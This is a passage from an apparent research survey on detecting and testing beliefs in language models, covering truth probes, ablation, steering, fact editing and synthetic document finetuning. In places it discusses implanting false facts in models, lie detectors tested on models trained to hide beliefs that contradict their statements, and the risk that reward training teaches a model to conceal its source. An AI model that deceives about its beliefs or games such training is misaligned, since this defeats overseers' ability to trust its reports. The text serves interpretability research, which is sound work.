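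However, many things besides truth have this consistency. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe with the lowest possible loss classifies questions by that property. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question is about animals, and the reverse when it isn't. The two outputs for each question add up to 1 and neither is near 0.5, so the loss is zero even though the probe has learned nothing about truth. A probe that gives every false text 1 and every true text 0 also has zero loss, so someone still has to decide whether 1 or 0 means "true".

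The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews, where the question is whether a review is positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with perfect accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the added word doesn't simply cancel out, even though it is the same in both texts of a pair, because a shared feature can still induce a difference between them. For example, the model might represent "Shed" followed by "positive" differently from "Banana" followed by "positive".

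Real datasets are unlikely to contain a stray "Banana", but they often contain opinions. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Finding the direction along which the paired activations differ most works about 97 to 98 per cent as well as CCS, so the consistency requirement seems to contribute little. CCS finds whatever is most prominent in the differences between the texts, which may be truth, but the loss does not guarantee it.

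### Why "not" can reverse the scores

Labels don't solve everything either. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by splitting truth into two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, s\, t_P$$

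where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. Relative to the topic average, a true affirmative sentence is at (1, 2) and a false one is at (−1, −2). A probe fitted to affirmative sentences alone will use the direction (1, 2). A probe fitted to equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences will use the direction (1, 0), because the polarity-dependent parts cancel in the averages. The table gives the scores for both probes.

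| Sentence | Truth | Position | Affirmative-only probe | Probe fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | True | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | True | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris. | False | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe labels every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. In general, its score for a true negated sentence is the squared length of $t_G$ minus the squared length of $t_P$, so it labels negated sentences correctly if $t_G$ is longer, gets them backwards if $t_G$ is shorter, and can't separate the true ones from the false ones if the lengths are equal.

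The second coordinate is +2 for both sentences that mention Paris and −2 for both that mention Rome. It may therefore have little to do with truth and instead reflect the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, whatever the sentence says about them. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature of this kind. A cluster built from concepts that are often active together would be expected to behave the same way. If such a cluster separates true from false affirmative sentences, the researcher should test it on negations before calling it a truth marker.

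Bürger and colleagues tested the general direction on topics left out of training, and it classified affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-dependent direction scored close to zero on the negated ones. Adding sentences joined by "and" or "or" didn't require a third direction. True comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated from false ones only along the general direction, as if comparisons were neither affirmative nor negated.

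### Later layers and harder claims

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. For LLaMA3-8B, they chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate probe at every layer of four models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

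In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated sentences. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. Variation is proportional to squared length, so this ratio is close to the 4 to 1 in the example above. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and probes trained on affirmative sentences began to work on negations too.

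Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers may detect surface features, and that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing. A good score for the Eiffel Tower cluster in an early layer could therefore come from association alone, and the same test may give a different result ten layers later.

Truth is easiest to detect in a model's activations when the model can recall the relevant fact. Poulis and colleagues tested claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on these claims, while one trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with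 two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The models had up to 9 billion parameters, and the probes read only the last word position, so the models may have represented the answers elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found that the directions that distinguish correct answers on different tasks were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one task is no use on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes for medical questions performed worse on negated statements and on a different dataset, while a change of register (the style of language) left the direction largely intact. A truth probe is most trustworthy on claims like those it was trained on, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use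 it where the answer is unknown.

### How much the wording gives away

A probe's score has to beat the score achievable from the text alone. Garg calculated this baseline for several published probes, including Marks and Tegmark's, in *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026). Garg trained ordinary classifiers, without a language model, on the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement, and called the result a floor.

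The floor was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance for most sets of statements. It was 97 to 99 per cent for the number comparisons, because a sentence that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on such sentences therefore shows little about the model. Testing it on a different set from the one it was trained on is more informative, because the wording cues rarely carry over. The table compares the floor with the published probes on four such transfers.

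| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg expresses the gain as a share of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. For the Spanish translations, this share is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. So the probes trained on statements and their opposites pass this test easily.

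Probes trained on only one kind of statement look much worse. A wording rule learned from "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the opening numbers that made the first kind true make the second kind false. The 13B probe did hardly any better than this rule. On the negated cities, the 70B probe scored about the same as the floor, so a larger model does not prevent the negation problem.

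This kind of baseline rules out only what a classifier can learn from the words in the training set. It doesn't include the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, so a probe that detects familiar associations could easily beat it. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words is harder to explain by association. Together with the results on negated sentences, it is the best evidence here for a direction that tracks truth in general.

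### How context turns the direction

If a model is given a credible report that engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its activations for the claim that the tower is in Paris should move towards the false end of the truth direction. But the report might also change which direction separates true claims from false ones. A probe fitted without the report could then misread the new activations, so a change in its score wouldn't show that the model had stopped representing the claim as true.

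In January 2026, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured how much the direction turns when a passage of relevant text is added to the prompt (*How Context Shapes Truth*). They had four models support a statement and, in a separate prompt, refute it, with and without the passage. One of the two responses was true and the other false. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one, then calculated the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

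The vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers. In the Llama and Mistral models, the angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15, though it never reached zero. It then stayed level or rose again, depending on the texts. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Adding a passage also generally made the vector longer, so the true and false responses were further apart.

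The angle measures truth only indirectly. If a statement's label is wrong, both of its vectors are reversed but the angle between them is unchanged, so the researchers would have found the same angles if every label in their data had been reversed. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That difference affects the model's output and may well reflect whether the statement is true, but it also reflects the instruction to take one side.

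Even a short instruction can change the direction that separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones in the early and middle layers. Such instructions didn't make truth harder to decode. Probes trained on one-step sums separated true from false facts perfectly with them, compared with an AUROC of 0.96 without them. So researchers who want to compare what a model represents as true before and after a report should refit the probe in each context, or at least check that the old probe still works on settled facts in the new context.

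### The model's view and other people's

A probe could pass every test so far without showing what the model believes, because its training labels record what the experimenter thinks is true. To find out whose view the probe detects, a researcher needs to test the probe on claims that the model consistently rejects when asked in different ways, but that someone or something else counts as true.

| Claim that the model rejects | What a high score would suggest the probe detects |
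|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | What many people think |
| An obscure fact that the model always gets wrong | Some cue that goes with the experimenter's labels |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, following a story set in such a world | What the text says |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, following "Marie believes the tower is in Rome" | What someone else believes |

A probe's accuracy can be too high for it to be measuring only what the model believes. If the model is wrong about 10 of 100 statements, a probe that perfectly tracked its beliefs would agree with the labels on only 90, so a probe that agrees on 98 must also be using something else. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Across fourteen small language models, the advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction grew with the share of facts that the model couldn't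 produce. One possible explanation is that the full probe uses other cues where the model has no belief.

The best test would use models whose beliefs the researcher already knows. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Cooney compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that used the probabilities of the models' answers, and another language model that read the reasoning. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, only the language model that read the reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other three got much worse. It had an unfair advantage, however, because models were included only if their beliefs showed up in their reasoning.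 Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common opinion, because they used only uncontroversial statements. Adding a few misconceptions to the set may not be enough. If opinion and truth agree on 95 per cent of a set of 1,000 statements, a probe that detects only opinion will score 95 per cent, and only the other 50 statements can distinguish it from a probe that detects truth. The relevant result is therefore the probe's accuracy on the common misconceptions alone.

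The same approach works for opinions that were once common. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contrasts claims that people of a persona's era believed with claims that they too considered false. A model playing a medieval astronomer might say that the Sun goes round the Earth. If a truth probe still classifies that claim as false, the model is probably only acting. If the probe now classifies it as true but still classifies other falsehoods as false, the role has affected the model's internal representation of the claim as well as its words.

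A sentence can be true in a novel and false in the world, which raises a related problem. According to Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) is one of the boundaries at which truth probes stop generalising. A probe for real facts might therefore fail inside a story, and that failure would not clearly show whether the model had mistaken the story for fact.

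### What James believes

A model can confuse a fact with another person's belief about it in two ways. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, give the example of the 2026 World Cup final, which was in New Jersey. A model told that James believes it is in Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Their system, an AI that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments, found both errors in models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

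It then looked for the parts responsible in Pythia-1B, a small model, by switching off attention heads, the units that carry information between word positions. Without one head in layer 4, accuracy on what James believes fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts was still 0.71. Without a group of heads in later layers, accuracy on the facts fell from 0.78 to 0.21, and accuracy on James's belief rose to 1.00. Training checkpoints showed that the model learned to report James's belief early and the facts only later.

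Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have separate mechanisms for the two. But the World Cup example may have a simpler explanation. James's answer is in the prompt and the true answer is not, so one head might copy a place name from the prompt while the others recall a fact from training. A model could do both without representing anyone's belief.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) removes this difference by putting both answers in the text. Each passage gives the colour a character believes an object to be and its real colour, in random order, followed by a question about one or the other. When the question didn't specify which, the models gave the real colour, so they did not treat the two as equal. But the experiments traced the separation to how the model routes information, with the believed colour and the real colour sharing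 one slot. If models handle places in the same way, a probe that reads "Rome" from that slot can't show whether the tower has moved or Marie has made a mistake. The researcher would also have to read the routing to find out.

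## Intervening to see whether the model uses the content

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. To learn whether the model uses a cluster, a researcher has to change it and see how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest experiment removes the cluster and measures how much worse the model performs, which shows at most that the model uses it for something. A more informative experiment changes one fact and checks which other answers change with it. The hardest test for a supposed belief is whether the model's inferences and decisions all shift as a change of belief would predict.

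### Removing nine features

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so a removal experiment (an ablation) needs controls. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B while it did several small tasks. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words. For example, the right answer to any list containing "produce" and "smell" might be "find".

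The researchers looked for sparse features that were active just before the answer on at least 90 per cent of the prompts, and found nine in a TopK autoencoder. They set these to zero, decoded the result, and added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not also lower accuracy. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent. They also removed each of 20 control sets of nine other features, which matched the originals in how often and how strongly they were active, and accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent. Removing nine features of this kind therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 points in general, and the other 75 points of the drop came from removing these nine in particular.

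The size of such an effect depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. With a standard ReLU autoencoder, the same selection rule picked 25 features for this task, and removing them lowered accuracy only to 76.5 per cent.

The model clearly uses the nine features, but this is no evidence of a belief. They were active on nearly every prompt, whatever the right answer was, so their activity could not indicate which label was correct. They more likely support an operation, such as looking up a label in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like and contrast them with value-like features, which are tied to stable information such as which country a city is in. None of the pointer-like features they found was among those they selected for cities and countries.

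The Eiffel Tower cluster would need further controls. Suppose that the model can no longer give the tower's location when the cluster is removed, but still can when matched sets of neurons are removed. The researcher should then test whether it can still answer how tall the tower is, who built it and where the Louvre is. If it also fails on the height and the builder, the cluster probably represents the tower, and removing it disrupted answers about the tower in general, including its location.

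### Why activity is a poor guide to effects

Researchers usually record when features are active, then intervene on those whose activity accompanies the behaviour they are studying. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A standard analysis had ranked 39 features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's output on such prompts. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations less but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely.

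Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Recording more texts wouldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates are equal on all of them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the recorded texts, those records alone are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

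The model itself can supply the missing information. If $F$ is the output and $\Delta$ is the change to the activations, the predicted effect is

$$\Delta^\top \nabla F$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate. In the example, the gradient is (0, 1). Changing the first coordinate by 1 means that $\Delta$ is (1, 0), so the predicted effect is correctly zero.

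Across four models, gradient predictions had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-feature removals that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from linear probes. The probes read only the last word position, so they predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions. The researchers counted these zero predictions as wrong, so the low scores don't show that probes usually predicted the wrong direction. Gradients describe small changes, and for most features they became inaccurate when the researchers pushed the activation to five times the feature's observed maximum.

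A feature with a real effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for possible next words. Among the city and country features with enough data, removal shifted the scores in a consistent direction for only 5 of 7,715 features from the ReLU autoencoder and 14 of 1,167 from the TopK autoencoder. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

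This inconsistency makes features hard to use as controls on a model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence against their encoding beliefs. A belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should make "Paris" more likely when someone asks which city it is in, and "France" when they ask which country. Researchers therefore have to check whether the effect in each context fits the proposition, because averaging the effects would hide the differences.

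### Making a model talk about Paris

Researchers can also amplify a feature. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its observed maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. The feature may make words about the bridge more likely in any answer, including answers to questions about the model. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model had come to believe it was the bridge.

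The two explanations predict different results on other questions. Suppose that amplifying a Paris cluster multiplies the odds of answering "Paris" by ten on every question. The table uses invented starting probabilities to compare this effect with that of a firmer belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

| Question | Probability of "Paris" before | After amplifying the topic | After strengthening the belief |
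|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | 0.80 | 0.98 | Rises |
| Where is the Colosseum? | 0.01 | 0.09 | Stays the same |
| Name a city without the Eiffel Tower. | 0.02 | 0.17 | Falls |

Asking only where the Eiffel Tower is would give the same result either way. The last question is the most useful because the belief should lower the probability of a word that the topic raises.

A model might also mention Paris for reasons other than belief, such as writing a story set there or trying to sell a holiday. To count as evidence of belief, an intervention has to change what the model takes to be true, and the best way to check that is to try to change how the model represents a particular fact.

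### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Early on, researchers looked for the small part of a model that stores each fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave sentences with a missing word to the language model BERT and found the few neurons that most influenced the right answer. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer about 29 per cent less likely on average, and doubling their activations made it about 31 per cent more likely.

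Causal tracing is the method that Kevin Meng and colleagues used when they corrupted a model's activations for the Eiffel Tower and restored them piece by piece. It pointed to the MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the tower's name. The researchers then edited the weights there. Let $k$ be the input that an MLP's second weight matrix $W$ receives at that token, and $v$ the output that would lead the model to answer "Rome". The edited matrix is

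$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ records how the inputs to this matrix usually vary. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any other input $f$, the output changes by the same vector $v - Wk$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}f}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix and the two inputs have the same length, this is their cosine similarity, so the edit also affects related landmarks, just as changing the connection between two features does.

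The edited model said that the tower was in Rome and gave travel advice to match, so the edit did more than make it repeat one sentence. But the edit takes effect only when the model processes the tower's name, and it does nothing when someone asks about Rome's landmarks without mentioning the tower. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in one direction, and that changing both the link from the Space Needle to Seattle and the reverse link takes two edits. One-directional recall doesn't rule out belief, since people also remember some facts more easily in one direction. It would be stronger evidence against belief if the model said that the tower was in Rome and then, when asked to check a list of Rome's landmarks, removed the tower.

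A successful edit does not confirm where the model stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits often worked in layers that causal tracing had not picked out, and that the tracing results for a fact were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. One explanation is that an edit can override a fact anywhere on the path from the name to the answer, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. A researcher who edits the weights around the Eiffel Tower cluster and gets the answer "Rome" has therefore not shown that the cluster held the original belief.

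### Which other answers should change

A person who learns that the tower is in Rome will conclude that it is in Italy, but will not change their mind about its height. RippleEdits, a benchmark for fact editing, tests whether an edit changes the facts that follow from it and leaves unrelated facts alone. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the benchmark's questions using an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The table adds equivalent questions about the tower.

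| What the question tests | After changing Prince's sibling | After moving the tower to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the new fact with others | The profession of Prince's sibling should change | The tower's country should change to Italy |
| Reaching the subject by a description | The founder of Paisley Park Records should have the new sibling | The tower built for the 1889 World's Fair should be in Rome |
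| Using another name | Prince Roger Nelson should have the new sibling | La tour Eiffel should be in Rome |
| Leaving other facts alone | Prince's mother should stay the same | The tower's height should stay the same |

Typical editing methods do badly on both counts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that edits changed an average of about 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed, and disturbed about 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. An edited model may therefore name the right country for the tower because the edit disrupted facts about the tower generally, so researchers need to report both figures.

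If editing one fact disturbs neighbouring facts, the model may store its facts so close together that none can change alone, which would count against propositional modularity, or the editing method may be crude. How researchers present a new fact makes a difference. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models that learned new facts as isolated statements were worse at using them to answer related questions than models that learned the same facts through background stories.

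### Facts implanted by training on documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) takes the idea of background stories much further. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a false fact is true, then train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe such facts. For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the results with those from the best of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and from AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly.

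One of their 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used the fact generally, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the budget depends indirectly on the baking temperature. Models given the false facts through SDF or prompting usually passed these tests, while models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly.

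The difference between SDF and prompting appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another language model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Giving SDF models more time to reason made little difference.

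This kind of robustness is good evidence that a model is doing more than going along with its instructions, but an imperfect measure of belief, since a belief should change in response to good reasons. Consistency across tasks is easier to interpret. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it did not have a single stable view.

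Slocum and colleagues also applied an ordinary truth probe to the models' internal activations. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct claims they replaced as false. This happened whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by SDF, although the prompted models often dropped them when challenged. So the probe could not distinguish claims that a model would keep when challenged from claims that it would drop.

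The researchers trained a stricter probe to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and their dataset also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The true implanted facts were a control, because without them the probe could have succeeded by detecting the effects of synthetic documents. The probe still identified most of the falsehoods. Among the most plausible claims that SDF had implanted, it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

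A difference inside the model does not necessarily mean disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features that track how normal something is. A person can also remember a fact as surprising and still believe it.

If researchers had set a model's beliefs themselves, they could use that model to check whether other tests of belief give the right answer. Implanting facts doesn't easily provide such a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that confirming an implanted belief takes much the same tests as confirming any other belief, and the model may still be playing a role. If one of those tests is unreliable, it may be unreliable for implanted facts too.

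### When a prompt supplies the fact

SDF needs a separate round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact before its documents, and then gave the model new facts.

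A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. This rule separates treating a claim as true from reporting that someone supplied it. The original model often acted on the false facts but nearly always said they came from the prompt, so it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. The rate was 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

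The rule is sometimes too strict, because a person can believe something and still say they read it in a newspaper. The trained model cited its prompt more often for events that happened after its original training data ended. It had no other source for those events, so citing the prompt would be reasonable even if it believed the claims. It would be a better sign of disbelief if the model named its source and then did not rely on it.

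When challenged repeatedly, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained with SDF on each one. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded it for acting on facts without citing the prompt. Its scores improved, but the reward was nearly the same as the test, so the model might have learned to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly. They also examined the model with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, and found no sign that it was treating the facts as false. They still warn that the reward training makes their behavioural tests harder to trust.

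Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, whereas the model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability. An SDF model might therefore accept its implanted fact partly because it has become more likely to accept false claims in general. To rule this out, researchers should ask the model about other false claims that the documents never mentioned.

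### One belief behind many decisions

The tests so far have mostly examined a model's statements or assumptions about a fact. A belief should also combine with different goals to produce different choices. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and 13 of them called for decisions. Some of these decisions were framed as bets, some involved errors with different penalties, and some came with instructions to act above a stated probability.

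These versions can be equivalent. A bet that wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability is above $1/(r+1)$. At odds of 2 to 1 the threshold is 1/3, and at 4 to 1 it is 1/5. The researchers modelled the probability $P$ that the language model takes such a bet, or makes the equivalent decision, as

$$\mathrm{logit}(P) = \alpha + \beta\,[\mathrm{logit}(z) - \mathrm{logit}(\tau)]$$

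where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Here $z$ is the model's degree of belief, which the researchers infer from its other answers, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The number $\alpha$ measures a general inclination to act, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. With $z$ = 0.25, $\alpha$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 3, the model would take the 4 to 1 bet 70 per cent of the time and the 2 to 1 bet 23 per cent of the time.

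For the most capable models, this formula predicted choices well even when the researchers had fitted it to other versions of the decision and other subjects. For example, a formula fitted to medical cases and forecasts of social science experiments could predict decisions in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models' choices depended more on how the decision was presented, and when it was a bet, these models often acted only at a higher probability. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its belief when it has no reason to mislead.

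The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether a cluster encodes the belief. But the formula predicts precisely what should happen if a researcher changes a cluster. If the cluster encodes how likely the patient is to have kidney disease, changing it should have the same effect as changing $z$, and move the stated probabilities and all the decisions together. If the decisions change but the stated probabilities do not, the cluster more likely affects $\alpha$, and has more to do with caution or goals than with belief. If only the stated probabilities change, the cluster affects what the model reports but not what it acts on.

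### Strengthening the rejected answer

Some researchers have changed models' internal states and directly measured the effect on a decision. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after text that suggested a wrong answer. They translated each model's activations into text as it reasoned, and counted how often the right answer ("Paris") and the wrong one ("New York") appeared. The table gives the median difference between the two counts, as a share of the positions and layers examined. A positive number means the right answer appeared more often.

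| Text before the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city. | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York. | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
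| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of New York had much less effect than the false claim, so the measure does more than detect the city's name. The reliable source also had more effect than the unreliable one, as expected if the measure tracks belief. But telling Gemma to trust the user instead of itself lowered its score by 0.48, while replacing Reddit with an encyclopedia lowered it by only 0.18. This is harder to explain as a change in belief, because the instruction gives no evidence about the capital of France. It suggests that the measure partly tracks the answer the model is about to give.

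The researchers then tried to change the model's decision. They took an activation from which they could read the rejected answer but not the chosen one, and repeatedly added it to the model's activations as it reasoned. This moved the final scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Noise and unrelated activations had no similar effect. A shift counted as a success even if the answer stayed the same, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that the intervention could also flip the final answer.

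The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. By that definition, the experiment is good evidence that beliefs guide decisions. But "New York" is not a proposition, and a concept can guide an answer because the model is following instructions. To test for belief in the ordinary sense, one could strengthen the representation of "New York" and then ask which country's laws apply in the French capital, or where a French president would live. If the intervention only pushed the city's name into the model's answer, we would not expect these other answers to change to match.

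### Steering along a curve

Steering usually adds a fixed direction to the activations, but a model's states may not lie along a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a distribution with a given average and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution, so in that sense it had inferred both the average and the spread.

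The researchers collected activations for lists of numbers with averages from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. These activations formed a smooth curve, ordered by average. Activations for lists with the same average but different standard deviations formed another curve. A set of activations arranged like this is called a belief manifold.

A semicircle shows why the shape matters. Suppose the states for averages of 300, 500 and 700 are at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line from 300 to 700 is (0, 0), far from the state for 500. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along a straight line until the predicted average reached 500, the predicted numbers spread out much more. When they followed the curve instead, the average reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

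Steering along the curve shows that the model's view about the average can change separately from its view about the spread, at least in this range. The straight-line result alone might suggest otherwise. So when an attempt to change one belief disturbs others, the researcher should try another route through activation space before concluding that the model stores them inseparably.

The states also responded sensibly to evidence. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted average soon followed. The predicted spread widened, as if the model had become less certain, and took about 300 more numbers to settle.

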